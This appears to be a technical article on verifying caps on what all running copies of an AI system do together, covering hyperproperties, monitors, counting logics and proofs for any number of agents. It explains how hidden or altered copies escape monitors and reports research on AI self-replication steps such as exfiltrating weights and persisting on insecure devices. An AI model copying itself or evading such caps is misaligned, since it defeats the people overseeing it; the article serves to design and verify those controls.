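# Verifying population-level caps on AI when the set of instances is open or unknown

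## What a population cap is and what it takes for granted

A population cap is a limit on what all the running copies of an AI system do together. A bank might limit the total that all copies of its payment software may spend in a day, or a regulator might limit how many copies of a model run at once. More familiar limits apply to each copy separately, such as a rule that a copy may not spend more than 10 units or may not open a certain file. Because starting another copy is easy, the total can still grow even if every copy obeys such a rule.

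Interest in totals has grown with the spread of agents, AI systems that take consequential actions rather than only producing predictions or text. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that once many agents share one underlying model and interact, the main worry becomes the whole population rather than any single deployment, because a fault in the shared model affects every agent at once and adding more agents does not dilute it. Their numbers are illustrative. They also doubt that monitoring after the fact can help against irreversible harm. If they are right, a cap is most useful when someone can verify it before the agents' actions take effect.

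### The terms, and a payment agent

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system, with its own inputs and actions. A *run* is the recorded sequence of one instance's states or actions, called a trace or an execution in formal papers. The *instance set* contains all the instances a cap should cover. The set is *open* if it can gain members after the check, with no known maximum. An instance is *registered* if the body that administers the cap has a record of it. An instance is *hidden* if it belongs to the set but whoever checks the cap does not see it.

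Suppose all the copies of a firm's payment agent may together spend at most 100 units a day. The firm knows of ten copies. Each spent 8 units today, for a total of 80, and an auditor who checks the ten accounts finds every figure correct. But three copies the firm doesn't know about also spent 8 units each, so the true total is 104, which is over the cap.

The auditor's ten accounts are accurate, but verifying the cap also depends on *completeness*, the claim that the list leaves nothing out, and the accuracy of the accounts is no evidence for that. The auditor can tolerate some omissions, though. The 80 units leave room for 20 more, so two hidden copies using 8 units each would bring the total to 96, still within the cap. In general, if the known copies have used *K*, at most *h* copies are hidden and none of those can use more than *b*, then a cap *C* holds whenever *K* + *hb* ≤ *C*. A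 limit built into every copy might supply *b*. Finding a trustworthy *h* is much harder, and lowering *b* doesn't remove the need for it, since even with a limit of 1 unit per copy, 101 copies could break the cap.

### Why checking each run is not enough

Computer scientists call requirements of this sort hyperproperties. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as the set *T* of all its possible runs. An ordinary requirement, which they call a trace property, is a set *P* of acceptable runs. The system meets it when every run in *T* is also in *P*, so each run can be checked separately. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. One of their examples is a rule that the mean response time over all executions must not exceed one second. Whether a slow run is acceptable under that rule depends on how fast the other runs are.

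The payment cap is also a hyperproperty, and no trace property can express it. Suppose some set *P* of acceptable runs captured the cap exactly. Each of the thirteen copies, taken alone, spends 8 units and complies with the cap, so its run must be in *P*. The whole population would then pass, even though it spent 104 units and exceeded the cap.

Standard logics for specifying programs have the same limitation, because they follow one path of execution at a time. In *A temporal logic of security*, Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) introduced HyperLTL, a logic whose formulas can refer to several runs at once. But each formula still refers to a fixed number of runs, as Kontinen, Sandström and Virtema (2023) point out in *Set Semantics for Asynchronous TeamLTL*. A formula about pairs can forbid any two copies from spending more than 100 units between them, but thirteen copies can satisfy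 it and still spend more than 100 in total.

Kontinen and colleagues work in a different tradition, which evaluates a formula over a whole collection of runs of any size. For caps, it matters whether that collection is a set or a multiset. A set counts identical runs once, so if the ten known copies all did the same thing, it would contain a single run and the total would come out as 8. In a multiset, every run carries an index that distinguishes it from identical runs. According to Kontinen and colleagues, the multiset version fixes the number of parallel computations, while their set-based version leaves that number undefined and trades accuracy for easier computation. A spending cap needs an accurate total and therefore the indices, which somebody has to assign.

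Clarkson and Schneider's method for handling several systems also requires knowing how many there are. It combines the systems into a product, a single joint run in which every state is a tuple with one entry per system. For the payment agent, the cap then becomes an ordinary requirement on the joint run that the amounts spent so far add up to at most 100 in every state. Someone working from the firm's register would build a tuple with ten entries and correctly prove that those ten instances comply, but the proof would not cover any instance missing from the register. In the literature on monitors (programs that watch runs and report whether a property has failed or is certain to hold), *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) and the survey *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) similarly treat a fixed number of runs separately from a number with no prior bound.

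### Counts, sums, numbers active at once, and balances

How much a hidden copy matters depends on what the cap measures. The 100-unit limit caps a sum of amounts that cannot be negative. A cap on a count might allow no more than 12 copies to start in a day; *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* (2020) gives a formal method for counting runs, with a condition that rules out counting the same one twice. Because these sums and counts never go down, caps on them belong to what Clarkson and Schneider call hypersafety, where a violation shows up in finitely many partial runs and nothing that happens later can repair it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a set of runs that meets such a requirement still meets it after some runs are removed. A partial view can therefore be enough to prove a breach. If the ten known copies had used 101 units between them,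 the auditor could have declared a breach without knowing about any others.

The number of copies active at once differs from the number that have ever run. Hadzilacos, Thiessen and Toueg (2026), in *Generalized Compare-and-Swap and Space-Efficient Universal Constructions for the Infinite-Arrival Model*, make a related distinction for processes that share a computer's memory, between the processes that have taken part so far and the "point contention", the number of operations in progress at a given moment. A firm could start 500 copies in a day and never have more than 12 running at once. Checking a cap of 12 at once requires observations of the same instant, because a copy that runs for five minutes between two inspections appears in neither. One population can break both sorts of cap together. In an example from Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*,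 an agent allowed to spend 100 units and occupy one running slot produces two acceptable successors. Each inherits the full grant, so the pair can spend 200 units and occupy two slots.

Ratios and net balances are harder to audit. However high the mean response time in Clarkson and Schneider's example, adding enough quick runs can bring it back within the limit. Similarly, if a cap applied to payments minus refunds and the known copies' total was 110, hidden copies that had collected 20 units in refunds and paid out nothing would bring the true total down to 90. The total for the known copies therefore proves neither compliance nor breach. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) introduces a logic for expectations, minima and maxima over sets of runs. But an expectation depends on how the runs are weighted, and a run that nobody knows about gets no weight.

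### Where the instance set enters a safety proof

The most ambitious proposal for proving such things about AI is the "guaranteed safe" approach of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* expressly allows hyperproperties there. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Formally, the specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to one policy (a rule that turns past observations and actions into probabilities for the next action) paired with one world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The other copies must therefore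 be part of either the policy or the world model. One can treat all ten payment agents as a single large policy whose every action has ten parts, or keep one agent as the policy and write the other nine into the world model. Either way, a person decides how many copies there are, or by what rule their number changes.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. For an open set, the model would have to allow any number of copies. The 100-unit cap then fails in the model, however small the positive amount each copy may spend, unless the model also includes a gate on payments. One of their examples, managing a data centre, has a cap on computing power, but its world model includes separated tenants and cryptographically secured hardware, so an operator can know who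 is running what.

They also give a simple rule for a world model that might be wrong. If it fails with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. For example, if the chance that an unlisted copy starts on a given day is 1 percent, a proof about the listed copies holds for thirty days with a probability of about 74 percent. This is a fair way to discount a proof, but the 1 percent has to come from evidence outside the proof. Later work such as *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally, and correct them when events depart from the model. But a hidden copy that pays from an account nobody watches would cause no departure that such an agent could detect.

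### How the set gains members

New instances appear in four ways. Most commonly, users start them, as when a customer opens a session or an employee schedules an hourly job. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can log each start but may not know which accounts belong to the same person.

A developer may also publish the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no way to recall all existing copies, since people can store the files locally or host them elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risks from released weights as international and irreversible.

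Theft gives the same files to fewer people, without an announcement. A stolen file becomes an instance only when somebody finds a machine and runs the file on it. RepliBench, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tests the steps separately for the case in which the AI carries them out itself: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, copying them onto a computer and staying there.

That case, an AI that copies itself, is the fourth route, and it has come closer to happening. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the AI company Anthropic reported that small models could carry out many of the steps needed to spread across poorly secured household devices. They struggled to complete the whole sequence, which stronger models managed in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Geo News' *Anthropic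 warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning. Self-replication matters for a population cap both because of how fast copies could spread and because a copy made this way has no owner with any reason to register it.

### Unbounded is not the same as hidden

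A set of instances may be hard to check because it has no known maximum size or because it has members that the checker cannot see. Either problem can occur without the other.

Hadzilacos and colleagues study systems in which the number of participating processes is unknown and may be infinite. Their algorithms still work because every process acts through the same shared objects. A payment cap can use the same idea if every payment has to pass through a *mediation point*, a gate, broker or ledger without which the action has no effect. Each request must read the remaining balance and subtract from it in one indivisible step. If the cap is 100 units and thirteen copies each ask for 8, twelve requests succeed and the thirteenth fails because only 4 units remain. The keeper of the ledger doesn't need to know how many copies exist, but every payment must go through the ledger. Zhu and Wang,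 whose budget ledger covers the descendants of a single agent, list this condition, complete mediation, among the premises of their proofs, and a payment route that bypasses the ledger violates it.

The three unlisted copies in the payment example are the opposite case. They are few, and the audit fails because they pay by a route the auditor does not see.

| | The set has a known maximum | The set has no known maximum |
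|---|---|---|
| **Every capped action passes a mediation point** | A firm has licences for ten copies, and all ten pay from one company account. | Anyone may start a copy, but no payment goes through until one central ledger has deducted it from the 100 units. |
| **Some instances are hidden** | An employee runs unlisted copies on an office machine that can hold at most three, and they pay from a private account. | An agent copies itself from one insecure device to the next and pays through accounts that nobody has linked to it. |

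The headroom calculation still works for the hidden copies on the office machine. The machine limits *h* to three, so the firm can stay within its cap if it holds the known copies to 76 units and can show that no hidden copy spends more than 8. The calculation doesn't work for the self-copying agent, because there is no value of *h* to use.

The same population can also fall into different cells for different caps. A central ledger enforces a limit on total spending even when strangers run the copies, but it is poorly suited to limiting the number of copies, because a copy that never pays for anything leaves no entry and one that pays under three names appears as three copies.

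## Monitoring a cap while new runs keep arriving

Suppose the firm in the payment example has no central ledger that could refuse a payment. It can still run a monitor that reads each copy's run, adds up the spending and compares the total with the cap of 100 units. If ten runs have come in with a total of 80, the monitor can report that the cap holds for those ten. The further runs that are possible determine whether it can also give a final verdict on the cap. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* analyzes when a final verdict is possible for requirements written in HyperLTL, the logic whose formulas compare a fixed number of runs at a time.

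### Three ways for runs to reach a monitor

The paper distinguishes three input models. In the *parallel model*, the monitor has a fixed number of runs from the start and reads them side by side, as it might with ten licensed copies on ten machines. In the *unbounded sequential model*, runs arrive one after another and nobody knows how many there will be, as when customers can open any number of sessions. In the *bounded sequential model*, runs also arrive one after another, but their maximum number is known, as when a firm starts a new copy for each invoice and has a licence for at most 12 a day.

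In sequential monitoring, a new run may have to be consistent with every earlier one. A simple monitor stores every run, so its memory use and its work per run both grow. The paper's monitor saves memory by discarding any run if another stored run already places at least the same constraints on later runs. A spending cap is even easier to monitor, because a running total is enough to detect a breach. But if the firm wants to show an auditor which payments caused the breach, the monitor must also keep the runs that contain them.

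### What a finite observation can settle

At any moment the monitor has observed a finite set *U* of finite pieces of runs. A set *V* of complete runs *extends* *U* if every piece in *U* is the beginning of some run in *V*. An extension can lengthen the observed runs, add runs that the monitor has not observed at all, or do both.

Let *H* be a hyperproperty, that is, a set of acceptable sets of runs. Then:

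- *U* is a *good prefix set* for *H* if every *V* that extends *U* belongs to *H*.
- *U* is a *bad prefix set* for *H* if no *V* that extends *U* belongs to *H*.

A monitor can announce that *H* holds only when it has a good prefix set, and that *H* fails only when it has a bad one. Otherwise it has to keep watching. The paper calls *H* *monitorable* if every finite observation has some continuation that is good or bad. This requires only that a final verdict stays possible, so a monitor for a spending cap could run for years on a population that stays within the cap without reaching one.

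Bad prefix sets also define hypersafety, the class that includes caps on non-negative sums and counts. Clarkson and Schneider call *H* hypersafety if every unacceptable set of runs has a bad prefix set. For the 100-unit cap, any finite collection of partial runs whose payments total more than 100 is a bad prefix set.

The definition also explains why observing only part of a population can prove a breach. If that part breaks the requirement, it has a bad prefix set. The whole population extends the same set, so it breaks the requirement too. Hypersafety therefore implies *subset closure*, meaning that every part of an acceptable set of runs is also acceptable.

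The implication doesn't hold in the other direction. The rule that only finitely many copies may ever run is subset-closed, because if a population obeys it, so does every part of that population. But no finite observation can show a violation, since the copies might stop arriving at any point. A cap must therefore specify a number before monitoring can enforce it.

### Why observed compliance is never final

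Lemma 2 of *Monitoring Hyperproperties* concerns formulas of the form "for all runs π<sub>1</sub>, …, π<sub>*k*</sub>, the condition ψ holds", where ψ contains no further quantifiers over runs. According to the lemma, such a formula has no good prefix set in the unbounded model unless ψ is true of every possible combination of runs, in which case the formula rules nothing out. The argument is short:

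1. Suppose that ψ can fail, and that some finite observation *U* is nevertheless a good prefix set.
2. Since ψ can fail, there is a combination of *k* runs that makes it fail. Call the set of these runs *W*.
3. Take any *V* that extends *U*, and add the runs in *W* to it. The enlarged set still extends *U*, because adding runs removes none of the old ones.
4. The formula covers every combination of runs in the enlarged set, including the one for which ψ fails. So the enlarged set violates the formula.
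5. *U* therefore has an extension that violates the formula, which contradicts the assumption that *U* was good.

In the payment example, *U* could be the ten runs that spent 80 units and *W* a single run that spends 21. The same reasoning covers caps that no HyperLTL formula can express, since further runs could push the total over 100 whenever the observed total is below it. If each copy is limited to a small positive amount, *W* has to contain more runs.

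The proof holds however long the monitor has been watching. A million compliant runs may be good statistical evidence about the next one, if it comes from the same source, but like the first run, they cannot prove that the cap will always hold. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) prove the same result for a wider class of formulas. They also prove the opposite result for requirements that certain runs exist, such as "at least three backup copies have run". A monitor can permanently confirm such a requirement but never refute it, because the missing copies may still appear.

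*Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor based on this asymmetry. Before monitoring starts, the tool analyzes the formula to try to determine which verdicts would still hold after more runs arrive. If it can show that a violation would still hold, the monitor reports violations as final and otherwise waits. If it can show that satisfaction would still hold, the monitor reports satisfaction as final and otherwise waits. The tool's rules never mislabel a formula, but they miss some formulas that do have a lasting verdict. Some incompleteness is hard to avoid because, for the logic used, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula is monitorable when the number of runs is unbounded.

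The proof of Lemma 2 treats a run that will start tomorrow the same as a hidden run already under way, because both are runs in *V* that left no trace in *U*. In practice the difference is large. Under a daily cap, no new copy can add to the day's total after midnight. If every run reaches the monitor, the firm then has the complete set and can determine whether the cap was met. Any hidden copies would still be missing from its record after midnight.

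In choosing their definition of an extension, Clarkson and Schneider consider an alternative in which every run of the full system must continue something the observer has already seen. An observation would then also record which runs do *not* occur. They reject this alternative because an outside observer can see what a system does but not what it is unable to do. The rejected definition is very nearly the claim that a register of instances is complete, so an auditor who accepts that claim is relying on a kind of information that watching runs could not have provided.

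### What a known maximum changes

In the bounded model, step 3 of the proof eventually fails. Once the maximum number of runs has arrived, *W* can no longer be added, and an extension can only lengthen the existing runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* uses this as a stop condition in its algorithm. The limit also makes a further class of requirements monitorable, such as the rule that every copy that makes payments must have them approved by some other copy. With no limit on the number of runs, a missing approver might still arrive, and an approved population might still gain a copy that nobody approves, so the monitor can never give a final verdict. With a limit of 12, it can wait for the twelfth run and then check.

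However, a limit on the number of runs isn't quite enough for a spending cap, because a run that hasn't ended can keep spending. Suppose at most 12 copies can run in a day, and ten have finished after spending a total of 80 units. If nothing limits what one copy can spend, the monitor has to wait until the other two finish. If each copy can spend at most 10 units, the highest possible total is 80 + 2 × 10 = 100, and the monitor can announce compliance immediately. The headroom calculation from the previous section therefore also tests for a good prefix set.

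The whole gain depends on the limit of 12 copies. If that limit comes from a licence that the software doesn't enforce, a thirteenth copy can start, and the announcement was premature.

### How many runs it takes to prove a breach

Proving a breach, by contrast, requires no maximum, but the amount of evidence needed varies. Suppose every copy that spends anything spends at least 8 units. Then 13 runs are always enough to prove a breach of the 100-unit cap. If 13 or more copies have spent anything, any 13 of them have spent at least 104 units in total. If fewer have, the auditor can present all of them. Twelve runs are not always enough, because 13 copies that spend 8 units each break the cap, but any 12 of them account for only 96 units.

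Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k-safety* if *k* runs are always enough to show a violation, so the cap here is 13-safety. They prove that their product construction, applied to *k* copies of the system, turns such a requirement into an ordinary safety property. For a cap *C* and a minimum contribution *m*, the required *k* is *C*/*m* rounded down, plus one. It grows quickly as *m* shrinks, reaching 1,001 runs for a minimum of 0.1 units.

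If contributions can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number *k* of copies is enough to expose every breach. For any *k*, if *k* + 1 copies spend 100/*k* units each, any *k* of them comply because they have spent exactly 100, but all of them together exceed the cap. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example in which a system splits secrets into shares and must never output all of any secret's shares, however many shares there are. Each breach still has a finite proof, so a monitor that keeps a running total will catch it. But a designer can't write the cap as one HyperLTL formula of fixed length.

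A minimum charge per copy could therefore protect a cap against large numbers of tiny payments. If the ledger records at least 1 unit for every copy that spends anything, 101 runs are always enough. But the cap then limits charged units, which can exceed actual spending.

### Counting properties

Researchers have studied caps on the number of copies more directly. In *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019) study requirements that limit how many runs can be related in a given way. They add a counting operator to HyperLTL, written #σ:*A*. ψ, which gives the number of runs σ that satisfy ψ and differ from one another in the features listed in *A*. A requirement compares this number with a bound *n*.

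The operator doesn't make the logic more expressive. "At most 12 copies make a payment" means that among any 13 different runs, at least one makes no payment, and HyperLTL can express that with 13 universal quantifiers. An upper bound of *n* needs *n* + 1 quantifiers, so Lemma 2 applies to every such cap. With a cap of 12, a thirteenth paying run proves a breach, but in the unbounded model no number of observed runs is enough to prove compliance.

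The operator makes checking much more efficient. Finkbeiner and colleagues mainly apply it to limiting how much a program reveals about a secret. Allowing at most *c* bits to leak means ruling out 2<sup>*c*</sup> + 1 runs with the same visible input and different outputs, so a limit of 10 bits involves comparing 1,025 runs at once. The standard method combines that many copies of the system. Finkbeiner and colleagues instead count solutions, using an algorithm whose memory use grows only with the logarithm of the bound.

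*Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* lets the bound be a formula, so one proof can cover every value of a parameter, such as the length of a password or the size of a memory. Its method matches runs of the system with solutions of a logical formula, then uses combinatorics to bound the number of solutions. The older approach needed a specific number for the bound each time, and timed out on an 8-bit leakage limit for an 8-bit password.

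Lemma 2 does not apply to either method, because both work from a mathematical model that already determines all the system's runs, not from observation. A firm that designs its own launching software can sensibly use them to check that the software cannot start a thirteenth copy. The result does not cover copies that start by some other route. Proofs that hold for every number of agents, discussed in the next section, also need a model of what each agent can do.

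### Ratio caps

Suppose a regulator allows at most 5 percent of all runs to end in a failed payment. After 100 runs the monitor has counted 6 failures, so the rate is 6 percent and the population is over the limit. If the next 100 runs have no failures, the rate falls to 3 percent and the population complies. Enough later failures could push the rate back over the limit.

In this case the monitor can never conclude that the cap is met or that it is broken. Adding enough clean runs to any observation brings it within the cap, so there are no bad prefix sets. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind *hyperliveness* and include their limit on mean response time as an example. Adding enough failures to any observation breaks the cap, so there are no good prefix sets either.

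This gives an operator an unwelcome option. Anyone able to start cheap, harmless runs can repair a bad ratio without preventing a single failure.

A known maximum number of runs helps here too. If at most 110 runs can take place, 6 failures make a rate of at least 6/110, or about 5.5 percent, so the breach becomes final at the sixth failure. Without a maximum, a regulator could cap the number of failures, though this would treat a busy day and a quiet day alike. It could also fix the batch and allow at most 5 failures among the first 100 runs to finish. A sixth failure is then a final breach, and a batch that ends with 5 or fewer finally complies, provided that every run reaches the monitor and somebody reliably records the order in which runs finish.

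### Identical runs count once

Almost all of this theory describes a population as a set of runs, so identical runs count only once. This is why the earlier total for ten identical copies was 8 units instead of 80. Merging identical runs also affects the other calculations, and not always in the same direction.

For counts, the problem comes from the definitions. Finkbeiner and colleagues' operator counts only runs that differ in the listed features, and *Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties Using Trace Enumeration Relations* requires the counted runs to be pairwise different. This is right for leakage, since an observer learns no more from two runs with the same output than from one. But it is wrong for a cap on copies, because a thousand copies that all pay the same invoice in the same way would count as one.

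With sums and counts, merging can only make the figure too low, so a monitor may miss a breach but won't report a false one. With averages, merging can also make the figure too high, so a reported breach may be false. Clarkson and Schneider define the mean response time over the union of the runs' sets of response times, so equal times merge. If 99 runs each respond in 0.5 seconds and one takes 3 seconds, the true mean is 0.525 seconds. But the set of distinct times is {0.5, 3}, which has a mean of 1.75 seconds, so a population that easily meets a one-second limit appears to break it.

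The remedy is to give each run an identity, such as an instance number present in every state, and to list that number among the features that distinguish runs. The number has to come from outside the copy. If a copy keeps its number in its own files, anyone who duplicates the files also duplicates the number, and the two runs may merge again.

*Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) identifies runs by location. It models the system as a function that assigns one run to each location in a finite set, so two locations with identical runs remain distinct. A formula can also specify that two variables refer to different locations, and so require that *another* copy does something.

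Aceto and colleagues study two arrangements. One central monitor can watch every location, or each location can have its own monitor that exchanges messages with the rest until they agree on a verdict. The second arrangement suits a firm whose machines are far apart, or whose departments don't want to send full logs to one place. Aceto and colleagues prove that, for suitable classes of formulas, both kinds of monitor give only correct verdicts and detect every violation.

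Those guarantees cover only the locations present at the start. A copy on an eleventh machine has no monitor, and the other ten receive no message about it. Two copies on one machine cause a different problem, because each location has only one run. If that run interleaves both copies' actions, their total spending is still correct, but counting locations gives one copy instead of two.

### What knowledge of the system adds

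The unbounded model is pessimistic because it treats every conceivable run as possible. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) instead uses what is known about the system to narrow the possibilities. Let *S* be the collection of behaviours the system can produce, where each behaviour is a set of runs. An observation settles a requirement if the behaviours in *S* that extend it either all satisfy the requirement or all violate it. A *black-box* monitor allows every behaviour, a *white-box* monitor uses an exact description of the system, and a *gray-box* monitor uses an approximate one.

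A monitor in this scheme returns "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". It is *sound* if it returns "satisfied" or "violated" only when the behaviours in *S* justify that verdict. A monitor that always returns "unknown" is therefore sound, but it never determines whether the cap is met.

Stucki and colleagues' main example is a privacy rule under which a service should collect only data that can affect its output. A function that receives two numbers and returns the first breaks this rule, because the second number never affects the output. A black-box monitor might see the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2) both produce the output 1, but it cannot declare a violation, because the second number might affect the output when the first is different. A monitor that can analyse the program can rule this out and declare the violation after two runs. Compliance is harder to prove, and Stucki and colleagues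 show that their monitor can confirm that a function obeys the rule only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Chalupa and colleagues add knowledge differently. Their monitors can use *generators*, functions that construct runs, rather than wait to observe them. To establish that a rule holds for all runs of a system, a monitor can check the constructed runs instead, provided that the generator *over-approximates* the system, meaning that it produces at least every run the system can produce. A constructed run that breaks the rule may be a false alarm, however, because the system might never produce that run.

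For a cap, the limits of 12 copies a day and 10 units per copy are knowledge of this kind. If ten copies have finished with a total of 80 units, the remaining two can add at most 20, so the final total cannot exceed 100 and "satisfied" is a justified answer. A generator that covers everything one copy can do may establish the 10-unit limit, but the limit on the number of copies has to come from another source.

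### When someone changes the software around a copy

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, which gives the model its instructions, passes its requests to other programs and enforces limits. Suppose the 10-unit limit is in that software. Somebody runs the same model in a different program, without the limit, alongside the firm's ten copies. The altered copy spends 50 units, bringing the true total to 130.

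If the altered copy is hidden, the monitor still has ten finished runs with a total of 80. This observation is consistent with *S*, so the monitor outputs "satisfied". The verdict does not violate the monitor's definition of soundness, because that definition covers only the behaviours in *S*, and the actual population is no longer one of them.

If the monitor does see the altered copy, no behaviour in *S* extends the observation, because none contains a copy that spends 50 units. "Every extension in *S* complies" and "every extension in *S* violates the cap" are then both true, simply because there are no extensions. The conditions for a sound monitor apply to both statements at once and together permit only the answer "unknown", even though the monitor has observed 130 units of spending. A practical monitor should therefore check whether each observation fits the description of the system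 before using that description, and treat a mismatch as an alarm. It should also keep a running total of spending that doesn't depend on *S*. As long as payments cannot be negative, that total proves the breach no matter what software the copies were using.

The condition set by Chalupa and colleagues tests whether a generator built from a given piece of knowledge still produces every run that can occur once the altered copy belongs to the system. A generator built from the firm's own software fails because it never produces a run that spends 50 units. The firm could widen it to cover the model inside any software, but the wider version has no 10-unit limit, so it can't prove compliance. A limit that the firm's bank applies to each payment account passes the test if every copy has to pay through such an account, because changing the software around the model doesn't change the bank's limit.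 The firm would also need to know how many accounts the copies can use, since the limit applies to each account rather than each copy.

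## Proving a limit for any number of agents

A monitor checks only the runs that have reached it, so it can't rule out a breach by the next one, but a proof can if it starts from a description of what every instance can do. Researchers in this field call an instance an agent or a process. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) develops such proofs for systems that agents may join and leave at any time. In one of its examples, trains come and go but at most one may be in a tunnel at a time, which is a population cap of one.

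### Trains, a tunnel and a light

Each train is in one of three states, *outside*, *entering* or *tunnel*, and starts outside. At every step all the trains act at once:

- A train outside can wait or approach.
- An entering train must enter, which takes it into the tunnel.
- A train in the tunnel can wait or exit, which takes it back outside.

An approaching train moves to *entering* only if the light is green and every other train is waiting. Otherwise it stays where it is. The light starts green, turns red when a train enters the tunnel, and turns green again when one exits. New trains appear outside, each with a number that no earlier train has had, and any train may vanish at any time.

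| Step | What happens | Train 1 | Train 2 | Train 3 | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | outside | outside | | green |
| 1 | Train 1 approaches, train 2 waits | entering | outside | | green |
| 2 | Train 3 joins | entering | outside | outside | green |
| 3 | Train 1 enters, train 2 waits, train 3 approaches | tunnel | outside | outside | red |
| 4 | Train 3 approaches again, the others wait | tunnel | outside | outside | red |
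| 5 | Train 1 exits, the others wait | outside | outside | outside | green |
| 6 | Train 3 approaches, the others wait | outside | outside | entering | green |
| 7 | Train 3 enters, the others wait | outside | outside | tunnel | red |

At step 3 the light is still green when train 3 approaches, because it changes only once a train has entered. Train 3 stays outside because train 1 isn't waiting. (Read literally, the published rule never lets a lone train in, since it requires at least one other train to be waiting. That looks like a slip, and it does no harm to safety.)

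To prove the cap for any number of trains, it is enough to show that two statements remain true at every step:

- (a) At most one train is entering or in the tunnel.
- (b) If a train is in the tunnel, the light is red.

Both are true at the start, when there are no trains. Suppose they are true at some later moment, and consider what can happen next.

1. A train can move to *entering* only on green, so by (b) the tunnel is empty. Every other train is waiting, so none of them is entering either, because an entering train has to enter. Two trains can't make this move together, since neither would find the other waiting. So (a) stays true.
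2. A train that moves into the tunnel turns the light red. The light turns green only when a train exits, and by (a) no other train is then in the tunnel or about to enter it. So (b) stays true.
3. A train that joins starts outside, and a train that leaves only lowers the count. Neither event affects (a) or (b).

The number of trains appears nowhere in this argument, so it covers three trains or three million, including trains that nobody has built yet.

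### What the tool verified

Kouvaros and colleagues wrote a tool, MCMAS-OP, that reaches such conclusions automatically. Imperial College London's download page for the source code, *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, describes it as experimental. For the trains, the tool verified that two trains are never in the tunnel together and that the light is red whenever the tunnel is occupied. It refuted a third property, that a red light always turns green eventually. If a train leaves the system while it is in the tunnel, it never exits the tunnel, so the cap still holds but the light stays red forever and no other train gets through. In *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, a survey of this field, Esparza (2014) warns that a process may similarly take a shared lock and leave without returning it.

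In the other example, any number of robots move along a track with four positions. Each robot's sensor may be wrong by one position, and the robot must stop at position 2 or 3 and never reach position 4. The tool verified all three properties that Kouvaros and colleagues expected to hold, including that every robot always knows that no other robot can ever enter position 4.

On an ordinary desktop processor, Kouvaros and colleagues built the robot model, which has 1.49 million reachable states, in 30 seconds using 199 MB of memory. The train model, which has 45 states, took 0.0023 seconds and 31 MB. These agents are very simple, though, and a quick proof about a three-state train is not much evidence that the method could work for an agent built on a language model.

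### How a finite check can cover every size

Kouvaros and colleagues handle joining and leaving by turning the open system into a family of closed ones, one for each number of agents. They give each agent two extra states, "has not joined yet" and "has left". If three trains join an open system at different times, it behaves like a closed system that has three trains from the start, some of them still waiting to join. The open system satisfies a property exactly when every closed system in the family satisfies it.

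The translation assumes that only finitely many agents take part in any one history. The number can be arbitrarily large, but the assumption excludes histories in which new trains keep joining forever. This doesn't hide any breach of a cap on counts or non-negative sums, because finitely many partial runs are enough to show one. The assumption can matter for properties about what eventually happens.

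That still leaves infinitely many sizes to check. A size *c* is a *cutoff* for a property if a system with *c* agents satisfies the property exactly when every larger system does. Checking the sizes up to *c* is then enough. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) gives a short history of the idea, including an extension to programs that create new threads as they run.

Without a proved cutoff, successful checks at some population sizes don't prove that a cap holds at every size. Payment agents that spend 8 units each stay within a combined cap of 100 units when there are up to 12 of them, but exceed it when there are 13. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) gives a less obvious example, in which a robot cannon guards a position against attacking robots. If each blast is certain to hit only one of the robots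 in its path, the defence works against a single attacker, but two that move together may get through.

Cutoffs don't always exist. The procedure that Kouvaros and colleagues use for the trains looks for one if its other methods fail, and checks that newcomers can join only at points where they synchronise with the other agents. If the search or the check fails, the procedure returns no answer. Felli and colleagues avoid cutoffs. Their method searches backwards from the unwanted state for any number of agents, and they give a condition on how the rules are written that guarantees the search will end.

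### Why no method works for every system

Kouvaros and colleagues prove that the general problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every open system. Their proof uses a *lossy counter machine*, a simple program with counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero, but which may also drop by themselves. The open system imitates the machine as follows:

1. The number of agents assigned to a counter represents its value.
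2. To raise a counter, the environment (the part of the model that plays the role of the light) recruits an unassigned agent. If there is none, it waits for one to join.
3. When an assigned agent leaves the system, its counter drops by one. This is the "lossy" part.
4. A start-up phase lets the machine begin at any point in its program, with any values in its counters.

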